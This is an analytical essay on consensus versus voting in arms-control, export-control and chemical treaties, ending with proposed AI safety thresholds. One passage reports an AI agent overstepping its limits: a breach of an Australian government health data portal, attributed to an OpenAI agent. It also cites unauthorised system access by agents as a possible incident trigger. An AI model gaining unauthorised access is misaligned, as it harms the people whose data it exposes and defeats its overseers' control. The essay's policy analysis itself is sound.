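| United States | 42% | Signed 2013, renounced 2019 |
| France | 9.8% | Ratified 2014 |
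| Russia | 6.8% | Never signed |
| Germany | 5.7% | Ratified 2014 |
| China | 5.6% | Joined 2020 |
| Italy | 5.1% | Ratified 2014 |
| Israel | 4.4% | Signed 2014, not ratified |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | Ratified 2014 |
| South Korea | 3.0% | Ratified 2016 |
| Spain | 2.3% | Ratified 2014 |

Among the 25 largest exporters, non-parties to the treaty account for about 56% of the world's exports and parties for about 42%. In 2016–20, those same non-parties accounted for about 62%. Their share fell because Russia's exports collapsed, not because more exporters joined.

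If the United States had ratified, the parties' share of exports would be about 84%. By the participation arithmetic set out earlier, that might have justified a permissive threshold. But the United States did not ratify, so the parties accepted the permissive wording without adding American exports to their share.

The concession may have helped to bring in another country, China, which had abstained and was under no pressure to join. A government that guards its freedom to export might have hesitated over "substantial risk". But China's public objections in 2013 were mostly about procedure, so there is little evidence that it joined because of the wording. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom already applied the stricter "clear risk" test and did not need a permissive one.

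A state's vote in 2013 was a fairly good guide to whether it would join. A comparison of the roll call with the Treaty Collection's list shows that 109 of the 154 states that voted in favour are now parties, compared with 2 of the 23 that abstained (China and Ecuador) and none of the 3 that voted against. Adopting the treaty by vote let willing states go ahead, but it brought in very few reluctant ones. Some states that voted in favour, including Israel, Türkiye and the United States, have not become parties.

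Membership also doesn't guarantee that a state meets its obligations. Only 46 parties, about 40%, fully reported their 2024 arms imports and exports in 2025, according to a monitoring report described in ABC Color's *La opacidad en la compraventa de armas aumenta* (2026). China, Brazil and Germany were among those that did not. Without these reports, outsiders are even less able to find out how a party applies "overriding risk".

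### Three bans negotiated without a consensus rule

Campaigners who blamed consensus for the Arms Trade Treaty's weaknesses often pointed to the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. Reaching Critical Will's *Governments fail to agree on an Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) stressed that states had negotiated both without a consensus rule. States also negotiated the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons at a conference that allowed voting.

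| Treaty | Rule for the negotiations | Central obligation | Members in 2026 | Major states outside | Withdrawals, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Consensus, then a vote on the finished text | Refuse exports that carry an "overriding risk" | 118 parties | United States, Russia, India | None |
| Landmine ban (1997) | Consensus not required | Total ban | 162 parties | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
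| Cluster munitions ban (2008) | Consensus not required | Total ban | 124 members | United States, Russia, China, India, Brazil | Lithuania |
| Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | Voting allowed | Total ban | 75 parties | All nuclear-armed states | None reported |

All three bans are much stricter than the Arms Trade Treaty. A party to the landmine ban may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, and must clear mined land and destroy its stocks. This amounts to a risk threshold of zero, since the party does not estimate a probability of misuse or weigh any benefit.

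Breaches of an outright ban are much easier to identify than breaches of a rule based on a risk threshold. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the landmine ban during its war with Russia, and has since made and used new mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) describes the suspension as unlawful and the mines as a violation. To accuse a government of breaking Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, an outsider would have to dispute that government's judgment about a risk.

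A total ban also leaves a government with few options when its security worsens. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 because of the threat from Russia, and were the first states to withdraw from it. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and its officials have raised the possibility of exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

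All five countries remain parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, but they had much less reason to leave it than the landmine ban. The ban stopped them from defending their own borders with mines, while the Arms Trade Treaty only limits what they sell or send to others. The treaty's permissive threshold may also have helped it survive the crisis, because a government that sends weapons to Ukraine can argue that the weapons contribute to peace and security.

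The withdrawals are serious but still limited to about 3% of the membership. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined over roughly the same period, and Lebanon did so during a conflict.

A larger weakness of the landmine ban is that many states never joined it. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, a report from the AFP news agency, counts 35 states outside the ban, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States. Russia's extensive use of mines in Ukraine gave its neighbours their reason to leave. A strict rule can therefore become harder for its members to keep when a neighbour outside the agreement is free to ignore it.

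The ban on cluster munitions has a better record among its members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Lithuania became the first to leave, in March 2025. Human Rights Watch counts 124 members, which probably includes states that have signed but not ratified. *Литва выходит из Конвенции по кассетным боеприпасам*, a report on Lithuania's decision by the Belarusian broadcaster СТВ, gave 112 ratifications and listed Brazil, China, India, Russia and the United States among the states outside the convention.

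Among the states that stayed out, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send some to Ukraine.

Reaching Critical Will argued in 2013 that the two bans had halted or greatly reduced trade in these weapons, even among states that refused to join. If so, a strict treaty can affect states outside it by making a weapon disreputable or harder to sell. The planned transfers to Ukraine suggest this effect weakens when a war makes the weapons useful. Campaigners have an interest in crediting treaties they fought for, and demand for mines and cluster munitions might have fallen anyway in the relatively peaceful years after the Cold War.

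The nuclear weapons ban is the most extreme case. It prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By late November 2026 it had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) notes that together these make up more than half of the world's states. No state that has any of the more than 12,000 remaining warheads has signed or joined the treaty.

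Supporters consider the ban a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons because it puts them in the same legal category as chemical and biological weapons. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, opponents say the ban is divisive and could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty includes most nuclear-armed states, but it lets five of them keep their weapons for now.

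### Treaty design and ratification

Negotiators often accept permissive wording, hoping that more states will ratify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested some related ideas using an Uppsala University database of 128 arms control agreements. They measured the "ratification gap", the share of a treaty's signatories that have not ratified it, and compared it with several features of each agreement.

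They counted each agreement's verification methods and checked whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes and whether it was between two states or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. The researchers concluded that a treaty's design is a very poor predictor of whether states will ratify it, and that domestic politics probably matters more. The database could not test the second point, so they based it on existing literature and individual cases such as the United States.

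The American case fits this explanation well. But the study came out of a two-day research event and appeared as a blog post, so its result is best treated as preliminary. Design may also have an effect even though the study found no statistically significant one, because the measures may have been too crude or the agreements may have differed in too many other ways.

The study provides even less evidence about voting rules. The researchers did not compare treaties adopted by consensus with treaties adopted by vote, and they did not measure how strict each treaty's central obligation was. An agreement can have many inspections but a permissive threshold, or impose a total ban without any inspections.

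The ratification gap is also a poor measure of what a consensus rule is meant to achieve. It leaves out states that never signed, such as Russia and India for the Arms Trade Treaty. If a treaty were so strict that only ten small states signed it, and all ten ratified, its gap would be zero, but it would cover almost none of the trade. The measure also gives every signatory equal weight, so the absence of the United States, with 42% of exports, counts the same as the absence of Nauru.

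To test whether consensus improves participation, researchers would need to record the decision rule used at each stage and weight states by their share of the controlled activity. They would also need to account for each treaty's age, because governments can take a decade or more to ratify. Colombia, for example, signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and ratified it in 2024.

### Why these treaties do not isolate the effect of the rule

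The three treaties negotiated without a consensus rule are total bans, and the one negotiated by consensus has a permissive threshold. The voting rule may not explain this difference, because the states that choose voting are different to begin with. Governments that want a strict treaty may avoid consensus because they expect others to block them, and governments that oppose the treaty may not attend.

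Suppose that only A, B and C from the earlier five-state example attend a conference. They could adopt a very strict text by vote or by consensus, because each prefers even a total ban to no treaty. An observer who compared their treaty with one negotiated by all five states would mistakenly attribute the difference to the voting rule rather than to which states attended.

The rule also affects which states take part in negotiations, as the American condition for joining the Arms Trade Treaty talks showed. Some of the difference in attendance is therefore due to the rule, which makes the effects of the rule and of attendance very hard to separate.

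The treaties also differ in subject. A government can give up landmines and still defend itself with artillery and aircraft. The Arms Trade Treaty covers the trade in nearly all conventional weapons, which was worth about $70 billion a year when states adopted the treaty, and most governments regard much of that trade as legitimate. Nobody at the conference could realistically have proposed a total ban under any voting rule.

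The Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits an entire class of weapons, shows that consensus can still produce a total ban if no participating state is determined to keep the weapon. Reaching Critical Will describes the convention as the last multilateral weapons treaty that states adopted by consensus within the United Nations, in 1992. By the group's account, states repeatedly failed to do so again in the following two decades.

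The Arms Trade Treaty's supporters turned to voting only after the wording was finished, unlike the European governments in the talks on catalytic converters. The treaty is strong evidence that a vote can get a text adopted despite a few isolated objectors, but it doesn't show what the same states would have written if they had known from 2009 that a two-thirds majority could decide the threshold.

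## Consensus in updating lists of controlled goods

Adopting a treaty by vote doesn't settle how its parties will change it later. This matters less for tanks and rifles, which change slowly, than for computer chips. Suppose that in 2026 governments start to require a licence for any chip with a performance score of 6,000 or more, and that ordinary office chips score 1,500 and double in performance every three years. By 2032 office chips reach the limit, and exporters need licences for goods that nobody meant to control. Meanwhile, a new kind of machine that the list doesn't mention needs no licence. Governments would have to relax one entry and add another, and under a consensus rule one state can stop both changes. An AI agreement with a compute threshold would have the same problem.

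Listing an item usually means only that exporters must apply for a licence to export it. The exporter's government then judges each application against its own risk threshold. If an item isn't listed, there is usually no application to judge, so even a strict threshold has no effect on it.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement adds an item

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Russia, Ukraine and the United States are members, but China is not.

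Western governments set up the group's predecessor, COCOM, in 1949 to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc and later to China. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, any member could veto another member's export of a controlled item to those countries. One objection can also stop a shipment under the West African convention on small arms. When governments founded Wassenaar in 1996, they dropped COCOM's veto and left each state to decide on its own exports. They kept consensus for the group's own decisions, including changes to its lists, so one objection stops a new control.

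To add an item, a member proposes an entry, usually with a technical description such as a minimum speed or accuracy. Specialists from the member states examine it, and subsidiary bodies prepare recommendations for the plenary, an annual meeting in Vienna that decides by consensus. Members then write the change into their own laws. As Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes*, the lists are politically but not legally binding.

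Members also share information about refusals. If a member approves a sale of sensitive dual-use goods after another member refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years, it must tell the others within 60 days, though they can't stop the sale.

Many countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement also copy its lists, and Israel has adopted all of its controls automatically. A state that blocks a new entry therefore keeps it off the national lists of many more countries than the 42 members.

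### The deadlock since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put two members of the Wassenaar Arrangement at war. By December, an American official, Alan Estevez, said that Russia had blocked proposals for controls on quantum technology. The Netherlands, home of the main manufacturer of advanced chipmaking machines, announced national controls on such machines in March 2023 and planned to propose them to Wassenaar as well. Its trade minister thought that consensus was unlikely and that Russia might block the proposal.

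Members negotiate in private, so most of the evidence about the veto comes from governments that oppose Russia. But their accounts agree. SIPRI, which has no obvious stake in the dispute, also concluded in 2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries in all three export control groups it belongs to. Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

The group has still made smaller changes every year. In 2023, members added some equipment used to produce electronic components and clarified entries on sonar and encryption. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer considered militarily significant. The statement mentions neither quantum computers nor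 advanced chips. Consensus seems to work reasonably well for items no member cares much about but badly for those most important to military competition.

The slow pace has other causes besides Russia. Brockmann and Héau point out that members had been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and that these technologies change so fast that a proposed entry can be partly out of date before members agree to it. American interest has also declined. In March 2025, the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. The group might therefore have been slow to control advanced chips even without a Russian veto, though probably not as slow as it has been.

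Consensus also protects the controls already on the lists, since Russia can't remove them alone. This may help explain why proposals for a new group without Russia have gained little support. Governments would have to rebuild the lists and lose a forum where their specialists can still discuss technical details.

### Controls outside the consensus

Governments that wanted stricter controls began to adopt their own. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden among the EU members that passed national lists for emerging technologies. The law firm warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. A buyer might then avoid a licence requirement in one EU country by finding a supplier in another.

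A common EU list would solve this problem, but EU law allowed the European Commission to add an item only in line with commitments that member states had accepted in Wassenaar and similar groups or through treaties. Russia, which isn't in the EU, could therefore keep an item off the EU's list by objecting to it in Wassenaar.

The Commission suggested a way around this in January 2024. Member states would commit to controlling an item even though Wassenaar had not agreed to list it, and the Commission would then use that commitment as its legal basis. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that all the member states had accepted such commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Cyprus is not a member. In its memorandum on the regulation, the Commission blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of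 changes the export control groups had made in 2024.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Netherlands announces national controls on advanced chipmaking machines |
| January 2024 | The European Commission proposes a way around the deadlock |
| 23 May 2025 | EU states confirm a first set of extra commitments |
| 15 November 2025 | EU controls on quantum computers, very powerful chips and other items take effect |
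| 16 December 2025 | Similar British controls take effect |
| 15 April 2026 | EU states confirm a second set of commitments |
| 20 November 2026 | EU controls on more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment take effect |

The first EU-wide controls came about 32 months after the Dutch announcement. Finding a legal route took most of that time. The new controls took effect six to seven months after the member states confirmed their commitments. By comparison, changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2025 took almost a year to reach the EU list.

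The new route still seems to require every EU government's agreement. It replaced a consensus of 42 states with a consensus of 27 with more similar interests, so its main effect was to exclude Russia. An EU member that wanted to protect its own exports of these goods could probably have withheld its agreement in the same way.

### What the new chip entries control

The two rounds of EU controls also show how much technical detail a single entry can contain. The 2025 entry covers chips with a "Total Processing Performance" (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the second round adds data-centre chips that score at least 1,600 but less than 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the parts of the chip made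 with an advanced process.

Suppose a data-centre chip scores 4,000 and its relevant area is 600 square millimetres. Its density is about 6.7, so the exporter needs a licence. If a designer spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, the density falls to 5 and this entry no longer covers the chip. The larger chip costs more to make, but a company might accept that to keep a market. Regulators then have to decide whether to change the threshold, and they need to do so before many of the redesigned chips have been sold abroad.

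The other additions include machines that deposit thin layers of molybdenum or ruthenium and equipment that cleans single wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* also mentions tools for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. Controlling this equipment could slow a country that is trying to make its own advanced chips, including one that can no longer buy them.

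South Korea added advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to its controls on 1 September 2026. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, describes the roughly 80 changes as updates that the four main export control groups had adopted. This description is hard to reconcile with the European accounts of a deadlock over the same kinds of goods. At least some of the chip entries more likely came from informal coordination between governments.

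The Russian veto has therefore delayed these controls and narrowed the group of states that apply them, but it hasn't forced willing states to accept a weaker standard, because Wassenaar only sets a minimum. However, controls adopted outside the group have less claim to be a common standard. Wassenaar's lists apply to exports to any country, whereas the United States has designed many of its chip controls to restrict China. SIPRI worries that controls aimed at particular rivals will make other governments less willing to cooperate. China might also be less likely to copy a European list than one that 42 states had agreed on.

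### Chrysotile asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 governs trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Parties may still trade a listed chemical, but each states whether it will accept imports, accept them on conditions or refuse them. Exporting parties must make their companies respect that decision. A country that refuses imports must also stop making the chemical for its own use, so that it can't use the convention to protect domestic producers.

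The process usually starts when countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts then checks the evidence against criteria in the convention. If the experts can't reach consensus, they can recommend a listing by a two-thirds vote. The conference of all the parties then makes the decision, and under Article 22 it can add a chemical only by consensus.

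Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the most widely used form of asbestos and causes lung cancer and other diseases. The convention already lists the five other main forms. The experts recommended adding chrysotile, and the parties considered it in 2006, 2008, 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. At least one party objected at each of these ten meetings.

The blocking states have changed. Canada, then an important exporter, objected in 2011 but announced the next year that it would stop opposing the listing. At the following meeting, Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe and several others objected. Some of them might previously have been content to let Canada take the blame, much as quiet supporters of "overriding" could rely on the United States in the arms trade talks. Persuading the most visible blocking state may achieve little if others share its interest.

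Governments that object to listing chrysotile argue that workers can handle it safely and that substitutes cost more. They also fear that buyers would treat a listing as a ban. This is plausible, since a government that has to make a formal decision about asbestos may well refuse it. But the convention leaves that decision to the importer, and a listing would not take away the objectors' own right to use chrysotile. Their objection prevents other countries from receiving a formal warning.

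In 2017, a group of African states proposed letting a three-quarters majority list a chemical when consensus failed. In 2023, countries including Australia, Mali and Switzerland proposed a second list, to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference could not agree on. The parties had adopted neither proposal by the end of their 2025 meeting. Opponents argued that countries had joined on the understanding that nobody could outvote them on a listing.

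If consensus fails, the parties can amend the convention by a three-quarters vote, but they can't list a chemical that way. In 2019 they voted 120 to 6 to adopt a new procedure for monitoring compliance. They could in principle vote to amend the convention so that chemicals could be listed by vote too. However, the amendment would take effect only after three quarters of the parties had accepted it, and would bind only those that did, so the states that block the listing of chrysotile could decline to accept it.

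The 2025 meeting listed the pesticide carbosulfan, which the parties had first considered in 2017, and certain formulations of another pesticide, fenthion, which they had first considered in 2015. Objections under a consensus rule can therefore end eventually, but importing countries waited eight to ten years to benefit from the recommendations.

### How the Stockholm Convention lists chemicals

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. It also has a committee of 31 experts, and its parties meet alongside those of the Rotterdam Convention. But if the Stockholm parties can't reach consensus on a listing, a three-quarters majority can adopt it.

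| | Rotterdam Convention | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of listing | Exporters must respect the importing country's decision | Parties must eliminate or restrict production and use, often with exemptions |
| Rule for listing | Consensus | Three-quarters majority if consensus fails |
| Can a party stay out of a listing? | No | Yes |
| Expert recommendations adopted in 2023 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
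| Chemicals added in 2025 | Carbosulfan and some fenthion formulations | Chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals |

By 2025, the Stockholm parties had added 25 chemicals or groups of chemicals to the original 12. They had accepted every expert-recommended listing that the conference considered, normally at the first meeting to consider it. The Rotterdam parties had also accepted many recommendations, but after their 2025 meeting they still had not listed chrysotile, the weedkillers paraquat and acetochlor, or the fungicide iprodione.

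The parties to the Stockholm Convention have rarely voted. They first did in 2015, when India objected to listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and lost 94 to 2. A government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to negotiate an exemption instead, which may be why most later listings passed by consensus.

The two conventions impose different duties, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule. A duty to stop producing a chemical is heavier than a duty to ask before exporting it, which would tend to make the Stockholm record worse. But a Stockholm party that can't accept a new listing may opt out within a year, some parties have declared that no listing binds them until they ratify it, and exemptions let countries keep the uses they care about most. Many of the listed pollutants had also lost much of their market already, while companies still sell chrysotile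 and paraquat in large quantities.

These differences probably explain part of the gap, but the consensus rule is still a likely cause of the long delays under the Rotterdam Convention. Large majorities have supported listing chrysotile at meeting after meeting, and a few objectors have been enough to block it.

### Binding adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls substances that damage the ozone layer. Article 2 lets the parties tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already covers, through a procedure called an adjustment. A proposal must reach the parties at least six months before they meet. They must make every effort to reach consensus, but can vote as a last resort.

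An adjustment needs two thirds of the votes cast, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote. If all the developing countries but only 20 developed ones are in favour, the proposal fails despite having 120 of 150 votes, because it lacks a majority of the developed countries. If 26 developed countries are in favour, it needs the votes of only 74 developing ones to pass. No single state has a veto, but neither group can impose a limit without a majority of the other group's votes.

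Under the original 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave large users more weight. Governments replaced this rule in 1990, when they needed many more developing countries to join and also created a fund to pay those countries' costs.

An adopted adjustment binds all parties six months after formal notification, including any that voted against it. It does not require ratification, and a party can avoid being bound only by leaving the treaty.

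The parties to the Montreal Protocol have used its adjustment procedure to tighten controls quickly. In 1987, developed countries promised to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. In 2007 they also brought forward the phase-out of the gases that had replaced CFCs.

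Governments adopted all of these changes by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have discouraged objections, but they also had other reasons to agree. Scientists had strong evidence of the damage, companies had developed substitutes they could sell, and the fund compensated poorer countries. Governments might have accepted the same limits under a consensus rule, though they would have had more opportunity to demand something in return.

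Adjustments also can't bring a new substance under control. The parties need an amendment to do that, and it binds only the states that ratify it. They adopted one in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but contribute to global warming. Governments were willing to be outvoted on how fast to give up a substance they had already agreed to control, but kept the right to refuse controls on a new one.

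### Amending the Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations' draft Arms Trade Treaty of July 2012 let parties propose amendments at any time after the treaty took effect, but adopt them only by consensus. The draft was unclear about whom an amendment would bind. One sentence provided that an amendment would take effect for all parties once a majority had accepted it, but the next suggested that it would take effect for each remaining party only after that party accepted it.

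Article 20 of the adopted treaty allows changes by a three-quarters vote as a last resort, but a six-year waiting period prevented anyone from proposing one until 24 December 2020. A majority of the parties must also tell the secretariat, within 120 days of receiving a proposal, that they support considering it.

If all 118 parties voted, 89 votes would be enough to replace "overriding risk" with "substantial risk". The new wording would take effect only after 60 governments had formally accepted it, assuming the number of parties stayed the same, and it would bind only governments that accepted it. Countries that already refuse exports at that level of risk would probably accept it first. An exporter that preferred "overriding" could remain a party and keep the old threshold.

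## Thresholds proposed for international AI agreements

Governments have not agreed on an AI counterpart to Article 7. As of early October 2026, no agreement between them appears to set a level of risk at which a state must stop a model. But researchers have drafted such rules, and companies have written their own thresholds. Each threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, what the model can do in tests, how much harm it is likely to cause, or how much harm it has already caused.

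### Training compute

A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a government can apply the limit before training starts, when there is no model to test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such thresholds as an initial filter for models that might be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models with "systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties.

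*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals from 2025 that would ban training above a fixed amount of computation. They come from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; Anthony Aguirre; Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, whose *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a full draft treaty. The table adds the time it would take to reach each threshold with H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, running at full theoretical speed. Real training runs would take longer.

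| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 28 hours | 4 months |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None listed | 12 days | 3 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3 years | 320 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 3 years | 320 years |

The lowest threshold for a ban is a thousandth of the highest, even though all four proposals come from people who want strong controls. Miotti also co-wrote a 2023 proposal that set its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the level at which his later proposal requires a licence. Ordinary models grew a great deal between the two proposals, which may explain the increase, but it was made without pressure from any reluctant state.

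Strict compute limits are harder to verify than permissive ones. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A hidden container could exceed the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about four months, but would need centuries to exceed the loosest limits. The estimate for satellites rests on one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Inspectors could also trace chips. According to the same paper, researchers have matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the rest.

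A fixed compute threshold also becomes more permissive over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP run today. A reluctant state could therefore weaken the threshold by refusing to revise it.

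A threshold could also lead to disputes about which computation to count. Developers improve models after the main training run, and Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether a threshold should include this later computation. A treaty that limited each run separately might let a developer train one model in several runs, each just below the limit.

### Tested capability

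Capability thresholds apply to what a model can do. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for cyber risk if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold of September 2025 depends on whether a model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the same model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

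One proposal would set a common minimum based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts. No model had completed it before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10.

The result depends heavily on how evaluators run the test. Models do better when they can process more text per attempt, and performance had not levelled off at 100 million tokens (fragments of words), the limit that Anterola and colleagues want to set. A state that negotiated a limit of 10 million tokens would make the threshold more permissive without changing its wording. Allowing more attempts also makes success more likely. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding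 at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

Independent evaluators can repeat a standard test if they have access to the model. The most revealing tests require access to the model's internal workings, and Scholefield and colleagues note that a government's AI Safety Institute may be able to run these only on models developed in its own country. Other states would then have to accept that institute's results. The government with the most to gain from approval would judge the risk, as under the Arms Trade Treaty.

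Tests also go out of date when models become too good at them. Anterola and colleagues rejected a well-known set of hacking exercises because models already solved about 93% of them.

Precise thresholds also have a drawback. Participants in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more exactly a threshold specifies a test score, the less it reflects the danger that worries people. A former researcher at a leading AI company nevertheless called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed test will sometimes stop the wrong model, but a government can't easily argue its way around the result.

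### Estimated risk

A model that can hack a network does more damage if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted companies can use it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) therefore argues that a threshold should reflect the setting in which a model is used and its likely effects, as well as capability tests.

Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is then $50 million a year. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $200 million, so the model adds $150 million in expected harm. A risk threshold would limit this added harm.

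Their estimate for real cyberattacks starts from about $500 billion in annual damage worldwide. They calculate that the developer of a model about as capable as Mythos Preview would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of the level public access would create to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They stress that most of their inputs are illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

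A negotiator could change this result without changing the $1 billion limit. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If a state insisted on using that figure as the starting point, the estimated harm would fall by a factor of 30, and the developer could allow about 45% of the exposure that public access would create, instead of 1.5%. Anterola and colleagues consider reported losses far too low for this purpose, but a delegation could defend them as the only losses anyone has recorded.

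Outsiders would find an estimated risk harder to verify than a test score. They would need company records on how often banned customers get through identity checks and how often users defeat the model's safeguards. The estimate can also change even if the model doesn't, because attackers learn new uses for the model and defenders fix weaknesses.

### Observed harm

An agreement can also require action after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The passages on the channel in the two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not define an incident. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent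 gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

According to VOA, Australia attributed a breach of a government health data portal to an OpenAI agent. A similar breach of an American or Chinese system would meet Triolo's threshold, but might not meet Chan's if nobody suffered serious harm.

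Victims and investigators can often verify the damage, but may struggle to prove that an AI system caused it. A reluctant state could demand a high standard of proof, or apply the threshold to each incident separately. If the threshold were $1 billion per incident, 1,000 attacks costing $10 million each would never cross it, despite a total cost of $10 billion. The main weakness of this kind of threshold is that it cannot prevent the first disaster, but it goes out of date more slowly than the others, since a hospital shutdown is harmful whatever technology caused it.

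### Two draft treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that combines several of these measures. Models above a compute threshold would need testing by AI Safety Institutes or other public bodies, and their developers would need audits of their security and management. The treaty would cover civilian and military models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential. The proposal gives no figure for the compute threshold, because the institutes would set it, revise it and decide how to calculate it.

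If the institutes find that a model poses an "unacceptable risk", the state must ensure that the developer pauses work on it. The proposal also says that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is not unacceptable. When the evidence is too unclear for the institutes to reach either conclusion, the second rule suggests a pause, but the first does not require one. A state that wanted a permissive treaty could therefore accept the proposal as written and insist on the first rule.

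The institutes may ask developers to prove that risks stay below quantified levels. This could resolve the ambiguity only if the institutes agree on the levels.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies much more on fixed numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a threat to human survival.

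| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
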